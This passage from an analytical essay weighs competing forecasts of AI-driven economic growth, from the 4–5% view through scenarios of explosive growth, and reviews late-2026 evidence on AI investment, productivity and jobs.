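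The productivity formula gives about 14% for the extreme scenario, and the exact solution is 13.4%. GDP rises by much more than that because the capital stock also ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. This increase in capital is probably the least plausible part of the scenario. In the model, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of GDP, so 56% more of it is about two years of GDP. Building that between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take extra investment of roughly half of GDP every year. Even the substantial scenario would need about 14% of GDP a year, while all current spending on data centres and their equipment comes to about 2.5%. Better chips help because the same money buys more computing each year, but they don't make buildings or power stations cheaper.

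Korinek and colleagues test this assumption by making capital harder to supply. In the extreme scenario, GDP then rises by 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. Even then, the capital stock grows by a third.

Other omissions make the scenarios too cautious. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030, and it doesn't let better research improve AI itself. Even in the extreme scenario, ideas are only 0.6% ahead by 2030. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

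The paper also includes a survey of 10,980 American adults. Their median answers, fed through the model, put GDP 8.6% higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Around 10% of those surveyed held views in line with the extreme one, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

### The case for 4 to 5%

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, but they don't expect explosive economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though with enormous uncertainty.

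They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Expecting people to be twice as rich in 15 years means expecting growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. By the same arithmetic, 32% a year would make them 64 times as rich in 15 years.

This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but intuition about income levels isn't very reliable either. Hardly anyone in 1800 would have believed that incomes could reach today's levels. Growth could also reach 32% for three or four years and then slow down, which would meet Cotra's test without making people 64 times as rich.

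Moll and Imas then list five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth. The first is that automation happens quickly across the whole economy. The electricity example and the current pattern of use both support their doubts about this. The second is that people keep spending heavily on what machines make. They may instead spend more on land, work too messy to automate, or services where the human relationship is part of what they are buying.

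The third assumption is that someone buys the extra output and that firms invest to produce it. Imas's essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes how this could fail. Workers spend most of what they earn, while rich owners of capital may already have nearly everything they want. If income moves from workers to these owners, total spending could fall and the economy could shrink. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and practically the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. Investment in more chips and power stations also counts as demand, so whether demand collapses depends on what the owners do with their income. Governments could also redistribute the money. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI.

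The fourth assumption is that AI doesn't lead to cyberattacks serious enough to destroy economic value, and the last is that automated research makes technology grow explosively. Moll and Imas doubt both assumptions, but these seem less essential than the others. Attacks that destroyed 5% of output would cut growth sharply that year, but they would have to get worse every year to keep growth low. Some models of explosive growth work without any extra progress in technology, as long as machines can replace workers and are cheap to copy.

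Moll has bet on this view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win $60,000 if American GDP per head never grows by 15% within a year before the end of 2033. If it does, they pay $240,000 to the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) notes that the odds imply a 20% chance of such growth, and favors Moll's side. But 20% is a rough guide to what either side believes, because MacAskill's side would collect in a much richer world, where the money might matter less to them, so they could reasonably have wanted better odds. The bet also leaves a lot undecided, since Moll would win if growth reached 14%, and the extreme scenario would only just win it for MacAskill.

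### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy describes a feedback loop that accelerated growth for most of history. More ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop ended around 1880, when higher incomes stopped leading families to have more children, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, extra output could buy more AI systems, as it once supported more people, and growth would accelerate again.

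Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect growth about ten times faster than today's. One resembles Davidson's loop. Another is that a workforce of AI systems could grow much faster than a human population. The third is the one-off jump in output as automation spreads through the economy. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judge that none rules out explosive growth. They call such growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, which is a demanding condition.

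In a debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu said that double-digit growth has happened many times in poorer countries that were catching up with richer ones. This shows that factories, roads and institutions can change that quickly. But those countries could copy existing technology and buy machines from abroad, which the whole world can't do at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls 30% growth unprecedented even for countries that were catching up.

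In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% once AI has automated roughly 50–70%. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario also has AI involved in 30% of work, but growth there is 15%. The two 30% figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the comparison suggests that the forecasts differ because of the models' assumptions about investment and research as well as how much AI can do.

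### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek, in a review of growth models, describe two things that AI might let capital do. It could "self-replicate", when machines produce more machines without needing more workers, and it could "self-improve", when they also do the research. In today's economy extra machines eventually run out of people to operate them. If machines could do all the work, this limit would disappear, and growth would be:

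growth rate = (share of output invested ÷ capital needed per dollar of yearly output) − share of capital that wears out each year

The table supposes that the economy invests 30% of its output and that 5% of its capital wears out each year.

| Capital needed per dollar of yearly output | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| $3.50, as in the United States now | 3.6% |
| $2.00 | 10% |
| $1.00 | 25% |
| $0.80 | 32.5% |

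Replacing all workers is therefore not enough for explosive growth, because the machines must also quickly produce output worth what they cost. That might be possible, since much of today's capital is housing and offices that a machine workforce wouldn't need, and research could make robots cheaper. But chips lose value much faster than 5% a year. If 20% of capital wore out each year, growth in the last row would be 17.5%.

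The formula doesn't apply to a purely intellectual program, because people would still have to dig foundations and repair machines. The program could help somewhat by guiding inexperienced people through skilled jobs, and former office workers could take some of those jobs. But that would be a one-off gain, because it would use up a fixed supply of people. Sustained growth near 32% seems to require robots that the program can direct and robot factories that it can run.

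Even a fully automated economy would take time to expand. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the American economy sector by sector after complete automation, with living standards held constant and all the extra output reinvested. Energy production, the slowest of the sectors that growth depends on, can't double in the first two years, because the industries that make machines are a small part of today's economy and must grow first. It could double within about four years, an average of 19% a year, and growth could be faster after that. Even under assumptions that strongly favour rapid growth, the first doubling would take longer than Cotra's two and a half years.

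How capable people expect AI to become explains only part of the disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public to forecast American economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. Experts told to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, raised their forecast to only about 4%.

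Someone who expects explosive growth would reply that "many" tasks are not all tasks, and that growth might jump only when machines can do the last few essential ones. Coey says the model behind the economists' caution has nothing particularly "AI" about it and would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, so he doubts it will change optimists' minds. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups still disagree because of what they believed before they thought about AI.

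If AI could never control cheap robots, Moll and Imas's 4–5% would look optimistic for the long run, because the gains from intellectual work would eventually run out. If AI could control them, the range would look too low for the 2040s but might still be about right for the next ten years. RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045 also fall between the extremes, suggesting that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster.

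### Growth and jobs in late 2026

AI has had a clear effect on investment but only a small one on total output. Furman estimates that the United States is spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he found that the recent surge in spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or roughly eight weeks of ordinary growth. Three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which don't count towards American output. Including the rise in the stock market, which encourages people to spend, brings the effect on GDP to 0.6%.

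Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, describes AI as essentially the only thing driving recent American growth, mostly through investment and share prices. That looks right if one counts all data-centre spending as growth, but most of AI's contribution disappears once one subtracts the imported chips.

None of these figures measures what AI does for the firms that use it. Furman thinks higher productivity is just becoming visible "if you squint", but calls the signs debatable and small. Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, was still waiting for the boom in late November. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America put the effect so far at 0.1%, against world growth of 3.5%, but expects the eventual effect to be ten times larger. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* takes the opposite view and describes people producing thousands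 of lines of code in a day. These accounts are plausible, but programmers are a small part of the workforce, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more economic output.

AI sales are small on this scale. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, and OpenAI's was reportedly $10 billion. At that rate, the two companies together take in a little over $100 billion a year, or about 0.1% of world output. Customers presumably gain more than they pay, so the benefit could be several times larger and still be hard to find in national statistics. American spending on data centres is nearly eight times the two companies' combined revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to grow much larger.

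Studies of employment have found little overall change. In a 2025 study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched Danish workers' chatbot use to official records and found practically no effect on earnings or hours. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a relative decline of about 13% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those occupations held steady. Both findings could be true, because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone. But higher interest rates and earlier overhiring could also explain some of the decline among young workers. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted.

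### What GDP misses, and what to watch

Official figures leave out some of the gain. Suppose someone who used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return now does it with a $20 AI subscription. They save $280, but measured output falls unless they spend the savings on something else. Most help that people get from AI at home, such as advice about a rash or a lesson in Spanish, never enters GDP. Statisticians also struggle to measure quality, so a better diagnosis at the same price may count as no improvement. And when employees spend a year reorganising a department to use AI, the firm bears the costs immediately but gets the benefits later, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.

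Hidden gains of this kind could make 3% growth feel more like 4%. They could hardly conceal an economy that was doubling every few years, because such growth would also require more electricity, buildings and transport. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that uses this fact. Barnett can win if either world output or world energy consumption jumps by 30% above its previous annual peak before 2043.

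A jump in energy use would be a late sign, however, and investment should rise earlier. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* discusses a model in which the AI sector grows from about 3% of GDP to 8% by 2030, even in a moderate scenario. But firms may be overbuilding, as the brief notes, so heavy investment shows only what they expect. Long-term interest rates are also an ambiguous sign. They should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because people would have less reason to save, but they also rise when governments borrow more or inflation picks up.

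Relative wages may be a better sign, because they depend on the work AI is doing. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5% lower in 2030 than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other occupations 34% higher. In the modest scenario, both change by about 1% or less. A stock market boom alone could hardly explain a rapid rise in electricians' pay relative to accountants', though a rush to build data centres could cause some of it. The share of work that people do with AI should also climb quickly. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about 10% of the work it could help with, and the extreme scenario requires 60% by 2030. Their three scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so the lack of much change in the late 2026 figures is consistent with all of them.
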